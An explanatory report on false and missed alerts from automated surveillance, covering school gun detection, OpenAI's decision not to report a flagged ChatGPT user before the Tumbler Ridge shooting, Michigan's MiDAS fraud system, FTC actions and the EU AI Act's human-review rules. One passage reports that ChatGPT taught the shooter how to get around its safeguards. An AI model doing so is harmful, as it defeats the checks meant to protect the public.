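Most false alerts have no consequences for the people who send them. The one at Kenwood led to a lawsuit because police pointed guns at teenagers, but hardly anyone hears about the dozen false alerts that reviewers cancel each day. If a missed gun leads to deaths, the school will have to explain itself to grieving parents.

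This gives everyone involved a reason to pass on doubtful alerts. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a probability *p* that an image shows a real gun. Let *M* be the blame for dismissing a real gun, and *F* the blame for passing on a harmless object. To minimise expected blame, the reviewer should pass the alert on if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss brings 999 times as much blame as a false alert, the reviewer should forward anything with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being a gun. By the same calculation, a vendor would choose a low alert threshold, which matches the priority Omnilert described in its statement.

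A low threshold makes sense when a colleague will then spend a few seconds checking an image, but much less sense when armed officers will be sent, because one of them might shoot a student over a false alert. Students bear that risk, while the person deciding whether to call may mainly fear failing to report a real gun. Smith may have reasoned this way when she reported an object that she thought might not be a weapon, though nothing in the public accounts proves it.

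After Antioch, Nashville put Omnilert on more cameras and added scanners from another company, Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. Baltimore County kept Omnilert after Kenwood and retrained its staff. Jones, who had demanded the review of the false alert, also wanted to know whether the system would detect a real gun, because he had learned about Antioch.

More detection may not fix what went wrong in Nashville. According to Omnilert, a lower threshold would have made no difference because the camera was facing the wrong way. Running the software on every camera instead of a quarter of them might have helped, but at the same error rate it would produce about four times as many false alerts. In Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, says he has never seen one "where there was a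 lack of notification". He thinks the money would be better spent on things like counsellors.

Frequent alerts can also make people less responsive to a real attack. In May 2022, a gunman killed 21 people at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Bruggeman (2022) reported in *Uvalde school’s alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* that investigators found frequent notifications had made staff less sensitive to the school's emergency alert system. That system warned staff about police activity on or near the campus and did not use cameras to look for guns, but a principal could become just as used to repeated false gun alerts.

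Charles County keeps its system sensitive but sends alerts only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. "Principals are not security experts," Stoddard says. His team usually sends the principal a picture and asks who the student is, a question a principal is much better able to answer than whether a blurred object is a gun. Baltimore County's spokesperson would not compare the two approaches, but noted that her school system has far more students. Stoddard's arrangement would probably have prevented the stop at Kenwood. But if the security team mistakenly cancels an alert about a real gun, nobody else at the school will have seen the alert.

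## A flagged ChatGPT account that was not reported to police

At Kenwood High School, a software company, a school system and a police force each contributed to the mistake. In the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT, built the monitor, employed the reviewers and decided whether to call the police. Its software flagged her account in June 2025. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

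### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in general terms. Automated tools analyse what users write and how they behave. These tools include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories such as threats), AI models that reason about a conversation, and lists of known harmful material. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which colleagues rate the risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

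OpenAI can ban a user for breaking its rules on violence, but it reports the user to the police only if it also believes that someone is in danger. Although users can appeal a ban, OpenAI mentions no appeal against a police referral in its description, and no notice to the person it reports.

### The decision in June 2025

One of the lawsuits quoted in Bond's (2026) *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* alleges that the software flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers considered both a ban and a referral, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's wording has varied. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan". A believable plan for an attack next year would meet the threshold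 quoted in The Standard but not the one in O'Leary's letter.

Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send a police car to an emergency call, but it works less well for a company that is about to ban the user and may lose sight of what she does next.

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, about a dozen employees debated the account at the time, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. Some later reports changed this to say that all of the dozen wanted to call the police. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41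 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

Who overruled them is in dispute. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the decision came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs allege this "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in their decisions.

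### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

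In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so the looser criteria may already have been in force when the shooting happened. She did not mention anyone going back over accounts that reviewers had cleared under the old criteria. In March, Solomon asked Altman to reassess every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said Altman told him that reassessments were already under way. If staff had reassessed flagged messages when they relaxed the criteria, the police might have heard about Van Rootselaar before February.

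OpenAI has since added steps short of calling the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and that it may pause the accounts of users who keep returning to the subject. Since July, parents whose account is linked to a teenager's also receive a notice if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

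### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and came away disappointed. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly. After O'Leary's letter, Solomon said he still had not seen a detailed plan. By April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing the company's safety protocols, and Altman had apologised to the town. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

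The threat of legislation had not settled the matter by September, when the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the law had not kept pace with AI. She asked federal officials to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held responsible for criminal conduct arising from their technologies. That change would address what a chatbot tells a user, but it would not necessarily require a company to report a user to police.

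### Forty-one lawsuits

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries, first sued in British Columbia. Her lawyers dropped that case and took it to California. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports their reasons: Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and under British Columbia law the families of children who are killed can usually recover nothing. Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who were at the school followed in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the September cases on OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

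The province and the local school district filed their own suit on 21 September. They allege negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and they want OpenAI to pay for a new school, as Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports. By November, 41 cases were before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in San Francisco.

OpenAI wants Corley to dismiss all the lawsuits. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because the police officers, mental health workers and school officials are there, and a California court cannot compel witnesses there to appear. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) quotes the motion. Corley is due to hear the argument on 17 December.

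OpenAI also says it had no duty to warn anyone. American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. California's highest court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting, argues that a similar duty applies here. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

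On a strict reading of the law, that reply is strong, and so is OpenAI's point that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, since *Tarasoff* concerned a patient who had threatened a particular woman. But that point is a weaker defence of the decision not to call the police, because OpenAI's present criteria do not require a user to name a target. The company's other main argument, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, seems better suited to claims about what ChatGPT said than to the claim that OpenAI's staff should have called the police.

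### Should a company have to report?

Supporters of a duty to report point out that nobody outside the company could have seen the conversations, and that a banned user can open another account. Without a legal duty, each company writes its own standard and can change it at any time. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that only AI companies check their own safety systems, and that they profit from the technology.

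US law sets a precedent by requiring online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation for the first half of 2026. Those reports usually concern material that is itself evidence of a crime, and software can often recognise known images. But a violent conversation might be planning, fiction or venting, so a reviewer has to predict what the user will do.

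Predictions of rare events produce many false reports. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 will attack someone in the coming year. The company reports 80 of them, and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 other users. Police would receive about 5,000 false reports along with the 80 true ones, so 98% of the reports would concern people who were not going to attack anyone.

Each of those reports could bring officers to someone's home. OpenAI said in its first statement after the shooting, summarised in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. That is true, though it was self-serving to say so that week, and the danger is greater for someone in a mental health crisis who meets armed officers expecting a gunman. People with violent thoughts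 may also stop confiding them to a chatbot or anyone else if they expect to be reported. Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

A report also helps only if the police can act on it. The province asserts in its lawsuit that "One telephone call" could have prevented the shooting. But according to Mint's *Canada school shooting*, police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, detained her for assessment more than once, and seized guns from the house and later returned them. This history makes it uncertain that a call would have changed anything. It is also the best argument for making one, because the guns and the messages were more alarming together than separately. OpenAI's reviewers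 saw a user writing about gun violence but apparently didn't know about the seized guns, and the police didn't know about the messages.

A duty to report every violent conversation would overwhelm the police, especially because a company will fear blame for a missed attack more than for a needless visit. A narrower duty would apply only when a company's own trained investigators conclude that a threat is credible, and executives could not overrule them. This narrower duty would have covered Van Rootselaar if the plaintiffs' account is right. But it would also give executives a reason to discourage investigators from writing down such conclusions, so someone independent would have to inspect the company's closed cases.

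### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. That is not many for police to handle worldwide. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without that comparison, people outside the company cannot tell whether referrals have risen since the criteria changed.

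To show that referrals do good, OpenAI linked to a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was playing out a story with it. The referral may well have prevented a murder, but it is an odd case to present as a settled success while the man's guilt is disputed.

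No wrongful police visit after an OpenAI referral has been publicly documented, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Someone whom officers question and then leave alone may never learn that a chatbot company's referral led to the visit, and has little reason to tell a reporter that the police came about violent messages.

### What outsiders can find out

Because a single company is in charge, nobody has to work out whether the vendor, the school or the dispatcher lost the warning. Kwon has said publicly that the investigators report to him, which gives critics a person to hold responsible, as Thompson recommended. But the problem of many hands still exists inside OpenAI, which holds all the records, and the dispute there is about which executive overruled which investigator.

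It publishes much more about some of its dealings with the authorities than about others.

| Subject | Figures OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Government requests for user data | 794 in January–June 2026, by type |
| Emergency requests, and how often it disclosed data | 10 requests and one disclosure in July–December 2025 |
| Child exploitation reports | 126,597 in January–June 2026 |
| Referrals to police over violence | "Over 200" in July–September 2026 |
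| Referrals that proved mistaken | None in the October announcement |

The second row comes from a half-yearly report in which OpenAI counts the requests it received and how many led it to hand over data. It could publish a similar table for referrals to police, showing how many its investigators recommended, how many managers approved and what the police found. A breakdown by country, language and age would also let researchers look for bias, since reviewers may misread slang or dark humour more often in some languages than in others. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that, but Rijo found no commitment to include referral counts by country.

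So far, outsiders have learned about Van Rootselaar's case mainly from journalists and lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's internal debate, and Mother Jones published some of her conversations with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards. When provincial officials asked to see the conversations, OpenAI refused.

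On 3 December, Corley ordered the chat logs made public, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should let outsiders judge how alarming the messages were. To learn why OpenAI did not give them to the police, the plaintiffs also need the company's internal messages from June 2025, which they will probably get only if the lawsuits survive.

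## Making companies answer: Michigan's fraud flags, Rite Aid and Evolv

The lawsuits against OpenAI may fail because American law seldom requires a company to protect strangers. Earlier American cases relied on other legal grounds. People whom Michigan falsely accused of benefit fraud sued the state, its officials and its contractors for violating their constitutional rights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the weapon-scanner maker Evolv.

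### How Michigan found fraud without an investigator

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When they differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 by post. MiDAS had no means of judging intent, but it recorded intentional fraud if the claimant didn't reply or chose certain answers, even if she also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

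MiDAS then sent notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the amount. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days could lose her tax refund and then part of her wages. In the earlier cases, somebody had to act on the alert before it affected anyone, but MiDAS could turn an alert into a penalty overnight without anyone at the agency reading the file.

Some of the discrepancies arose because MiDAS averaged a person's income over a whole quarter, according to the claimants' allegations as summarised in the court's 2018 *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the next eight. MiDAS would spread her $6,500 over all 13 weeks and treat her as having hidden $500 in each week without work. Khadija Cole, one of the claimants, received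 a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded $4,706 from her, plus a penalty of $18,824.

Many people did not know they had to defend themselves. MiDAS checked as far back as six years, so it sent questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had long since stopped claiming benefits. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an old address. She lost $5,983.71 in tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016, and says she learned of the accusations only when she tried to claim again in 2017.

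The agency estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The 2018 order repeats the claimants' allegation that the state's auditor general reviewed 22,427 automated decisions and found no fraud in more than 93% of them, or nearly 21,000. Some of those people may still have owed money. Mendyk, for example, admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

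The 93% is the share of alerts that were false, like the 71% in Roseville, but the rarity of real targets doesn't fully explain it. A plate reader checks the plate itself, though it can misread it. MiDAS was supposed to detect deliberate deception but checked for an unanswered form or a ticked box, so it would have accused honest people however common fraud was. Agency staff decided some cases themselves, but they had to use the same rules.

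The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor found that the decisions had violated federal regulations. In a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to review the automated decisions and suspend collection. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies detected by a computer. These changes applied to future decisions and existing debts but did not compensate people for the harm.

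### *Bauserman*: suing the state

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in state court in 2015. They argued that it had taken their property without due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to be heard first. They relied on Michigan's constitution because states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court.

The agency first won a ruling that excluded most of the people affected. Michigan law allowed them only six months to give notice of such a claim, and in 2019 the state's supreme court decided that the six months ran from the first seizure of a person's money. The case could therefore cover only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, 17 months after MiDAS began running.

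The claimants won the larger argument in July 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can recover damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), the vote was four to three, and the court had never held this before. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, a guide to the state's law, quotes two exceptions. People cannot get damages if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy.

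Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that of the roughly 40,000 people accused, 8,205 were eligible and 3,206, or about 8% of those accused, filed claims. Claimants were to receive an average of $1,923 for their losses, plus a supplement of $1,139 each. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, covered hardship such as eviction or bankruptcy. The lawyers' fees were an estimated $6.6 million.

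Those who qualified each recovered more than the agency had seized from them. But Nakeya Brown, who drove from Florida to object, got nothing. She said the tax authorities first took her refund in April 2015, which was within the time limit. An administrative judge had ruled that she was ineligible for benefits because she had left her job voluntarily, which she denied. The judge in *Bauserman* apologised and said he had no power to reopen that decision.

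The legislature supplied the money, so Michigan's taxpayers paid for the agency's mistakes. The settlement did not require any official or contractor to contribute.

### When a vendor counts as the state

A second group of claimants, led by Patti Jo Cahoo, sued the officials and contractors in federal court in March 2017. They sued under Section 1983, the statute people also use to sue police officers. Two of the contractors remained in the case for years: FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency and managed the project.

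The US Constitution mainly restrains governments, so a private company can be liable under Section 1983 only if a court considers it a "state actor". In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), the district court describes two ways to qualify. The claimant can show that the company performed a function that belongs to government, but courts in this region accept only a few, such as running elections. Otherwise the claimant must show that the state compelled the company's conduct or was so closely involved in it that a court should treat the conduct as the state's own. A government contract is not enough, even if almost all of the company's income comes from such contracts. The state's connection to the company must also concern the conduct that caused the harm.

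FAST and CSG met the second test. Their employees worked beside agency staff and used state email addresses, and a state manager acted as their "dotted line supervisor". FAST configured almost all of MiDAS, trained the agency's employees, and agreed to produce templates for the questionnaires and notices. CSG led teams that included state employees.

Both companies also argued, with some evidence, that the agency had caused the harm, because it alone had set the rules. The agency gave FAST the decision rules to program. CSG had recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions and that the questionnaire explain the accusation more clearly, and the agency did neither. But CSG had also recommended the income averaging and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It had also helped the agency write a specification under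 which software would decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

The court rejected this defence in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of March 2021. It reasoned that several parties can cause the same injury, and that a jury could find that wrongful accusations were a foreseeable result of the companies' work. FAST also pleaded that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The court said the good-faith defence protects companies that rely on the law as it stood, and Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims.

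The companies' arguments worked against each other. The more closely the agency directed FAST, the less FAST had decided for itself, but the easier it was to treat FAST as part of the state. This makes it harder for a vendor to avoid responsibility by saying that the customer was in charge.

The reasoning may not extend to many police vendors. Flock and SoundThinking each sell much the same product to many police forces and run it largely from their own premises. Someone suing them would need to show that the police were closely involved in the particular decision that caused the harm, such as Flock's choice not to label partial matches. Elser's constitutional claim against Flock will probably raise this question. A company that counts as a state actor may still win. In *Ochoa v. Public Consulting Group* (2022), the Ninth Circuit treated two payroll companies as state actors for withholding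 a worker's union dues but still rejected her due process claim.

### How the officials escaped

The officials at first lost their bid for qualified immunity. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), according to Justia's summary, the Sixth Circuit held that the right to a hearing before losing benefits was already clearly established, so using a computer to end benefits did not excuse the officials. It rejected the claim of unequal treatment because the claimants had not alleged that the officials deliberately singled them out. The need to allege intent is a serious obstacle in any case about a biased alert, since software can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it.

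The claimants then lost their bid to represent everyone accused through MiDAS. Only four people remained, and all of them had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them of fraud, so MiDAS had not cut off payments they were living on. They had been sent notices, and months or years had passed before the agency took any money. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit decided that these facts changed the case because no earlier ruling clearly made such treatment unlawful. The last two officials, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, were therefore immune. One of the three judges dissented in part.

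Moffett-Massey ran the agency from April 2014, and her name appeared on the questionnaires. Soon after she had the automatic fraud decisions switched off, a federal official warned her that software could not make such decisions, and she disputed the warning. Geskey, who led the policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that the agency had ignored him. A trial might have established who overruled him. The appeals court did not need to decide who had, or even whether the notices were unconstitutional.

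Private companies cannot claim qualified immunity, so the case against FAST and CSG continued after the officials were no longer defendants. MIRS reported in January 2024 that "a separate federal lawsuit" had recently settled, but did not name the case or give the terms. If this was *Cahoo*, no jury ever decided whether the contractors were liable.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so the FTC does not have to show that a company acted as the state. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

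In December 2023 the FTC applied that test to Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid settled, so no court examined the evidence. The company said it disagreed with the allegations and had only piloted the technology in a limited number of shops.

According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a customer to an image, employees received an alert on their phones. They followed customers around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

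The system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. No shoplifter could have visited all of them, so Rite Aid should have known from this pattern alone that most of these alerts were wrong. In one shop, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another, employees called the police about a Black woman, although they described the watchlist image as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

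The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it or ask its vendors whether they had. It also alleged that the company did not track false alerts or enforce its own rules on image quality, and gave employees too little training about mistakes. One vendor's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy, which gave Rite Aid good reason to run its own tests.

According to the complaint, false alerts were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. The location of the cameras added to this disparity. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in one of those other areas was therefore six times as likely to have the system as a shop in an area where white people were the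 largest group. Rite Aid's choice of large cities probably explains much of that difference.

The FTC could treat these effects as part of the harm without proving that anyone at Rite Aid meant to discriminate. The claimants in *Cahoo* could not do this under the Constitution, so consumer protection law is a more promising way to challenge a biased system when nobody intended the bias.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any software developed from them, and tell its vendors to do the same. If it used another automated biometric system, it would have to test the system for accuracy and bias, tell people when it put them on a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert, and answer their complaints in writing. It would also have to stop using the system if it could not control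 the risks.

These requirements would have helped the people in several of the earlier cases, who had to find out for themselves why they had been stopped. But they had little practical effect at Rite Aid. The company said it had abandoned face recognition more than three years before the settlement. It was already bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025.

### Evolv's promises to schools

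Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are supposed to find weapons without making people empty their bags. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of deceiving customers, including schools, which made up about half of its business. Evolv had claimed that its artificial intelligence could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items, and that its scanners were more accurate, faster and cheaper to staff than metal detectors.

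The FTC's complaint against Evolv describes scanners that missed weapons but stopped pupils for carrying laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a pupil brought a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another pupil. Staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached about 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would have to check about 500 of them every morning.

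Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether the scanners worked. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed, staffing costs or its use of AI. It also let certain schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. Such contracts usually last several years, so a school that discovers a high false alarm rate may otherwise have to keep paying.

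But the settlement does not set a minimum standard of accuracy. Evolv may sell a scanner that stops half of all pupils, as long as it does not mislead buyers about that rate. A school that knows the rate and buys the scanner anyway would be responsible for that choice, but its pupils would have no say in it.

In December 2024 the FTC extended this approach to claims about bias. It accused IntelliVision, a face recognition company, of claiming that its software had no racial or gender bias without the evidence to support that claim. IntelliVision also settled. Vendors now have a reason to test for bias before they deny it, although they can avoid this kind of complaint by making no claims about bias.

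### Who was paid, and who was not

| Case | Defendant | What people wrongly flagged received |
|---|---|---|
| *Bauserman* | The state agency | Payments to 3,206 people |
| *Cahoo* | Officials and contractors | No damages from the last two officials; a possible settlement with the contractors |
| Rite Aid | The operator | No money |
| Evolv | The vendor | No money, though some schools could cancel contracts |

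*Bauserman* is the only one of these cases known to have compensated large numbers of people, and it took more than eight years. Each person's loss was also unusually easy to calculate because the agency kept records of the money it seized, while no similar record exists of the harm to the 11-year-old girl who was searched in front of other customers.

The FTC's settlements were quicker, and they addressed practices that no individual customer could have uncovered. But the FTC has limited power to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not obtain refunds under the section of the FTC Act it had used for decades, though it can still obtain them in some cases by other means. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, so a customer whom Rite Aid falsely accused would have to bring a claim under state law, such as false imprisonment.

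This route also depends on the priorities of whoever runs the FTC. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI development. That December the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews.

The FTC has authority over businesses, so it can do little about a police force that ignores false alerts, but it could act against the force's vendor for exaggerating the accuracy of a gunshot sensor or plate reader. State consumer laws may go further, because many let individuals sue. Henin's case against Omnilert, over a shooting its software failed to detect, includes a consumer law claim under Tennessee law. He may have to show that advertising aimed at a school district caused harm to a student who had no part in buying the system.

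## Does human review work? Experiments and the European two-person rule

Omnilert, SoundThinking and London's police all answer criticism by pointing out that a person checks each alert. The European Union's AI Act relies on the same safeguard. It classes many of the systems police use as "high-risk" and requires people to oversee them.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Vendors must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

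Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. The operator may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. A European shop with a watchlist like Rite Aid's would need two trained employees to agree before anyone approached a customer. The rule does not cover plate readers, gunshot sensors or weapon detectors.

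The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum work if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A national parliament could therefore exempt every police force in the country, though a force cannot exempt itself.

Article 26 sets out the duties of "deployers", the Act's word for operators. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Police arrested Robert Dillon nine months after the crime, so a force that kept its logs for only the minimum period might have deleted them by then.

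Article 26 has extra rules for police who search recorded images for a face. They must note each search in the case file. Fargo's police chief would have learned much sooner from such a note where the match with Angela Lipps came from. Police usually need approval from a judge or similar authority, but not for the initial identification of a suspect from verifiable facts about the crime. The searches that led to Lipps and Dillon might therefore not have needed approval. Police also may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on a match. Fargo could argue that it met this condition, because a detective also made a visual comparison.

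These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system, partly because the technical standards that vendors need were late. Systems already in use before that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that started using face recognition in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before the duties applied to it.

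### Comparing faces after seeing the computer's answer

The two-person rule relies on people being able to tell when a match is wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers looked at 12 pairs of similar faces on paper, with no time limit, and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The researchers had made half the labels wrong.

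| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label might have distracted volunteers from the faces, or it might have changed how much resemblance they required before saying "same". To separate these effects, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory. If *h* is the share of true matches a person accepts, *f* is the share of false matches she accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, then

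sensitivity = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Sensitivity, which measures how well a reviewer can tell the two kinds of pair apart, hardly differed between the labels (1.24 for "same" and 1.38 for "different", within the margin of error). The criterion, which measures how much resemblance she requires, fell from 0.27 with the "different" label to 0.05 with the "same" label. The volunteers distinguished faces about equally well with either label but required less resemblance when the label was "same", so an alert lowers the reviewer's own threshold for accepting a match.

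The effect is real but moderate. Volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the false matches labeled "same", and most of their mistakes came from the difficulty of the task. In the earlier example of 93 true alerts and 200 false ones, a reviewer who performed like the volunteers would dismiss 150 of the false alerts and 26 of the true ones. The share of false alerts among those remaining would be 43%, down from 68% before review.

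### What a second reviewer adds

If a second reviewer were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, only 12 or 13 of the 200 false alerts would get past both, and the false share would fall to 21%. But only 48 of the 93 true alerts would also get through, so police would miss nearly half of the people they were looking for. That is easier to accept when they are looking for a suspected shoplifter than when they are looking for a missing child. These misses may explain why the Act lets governments exempt the police.

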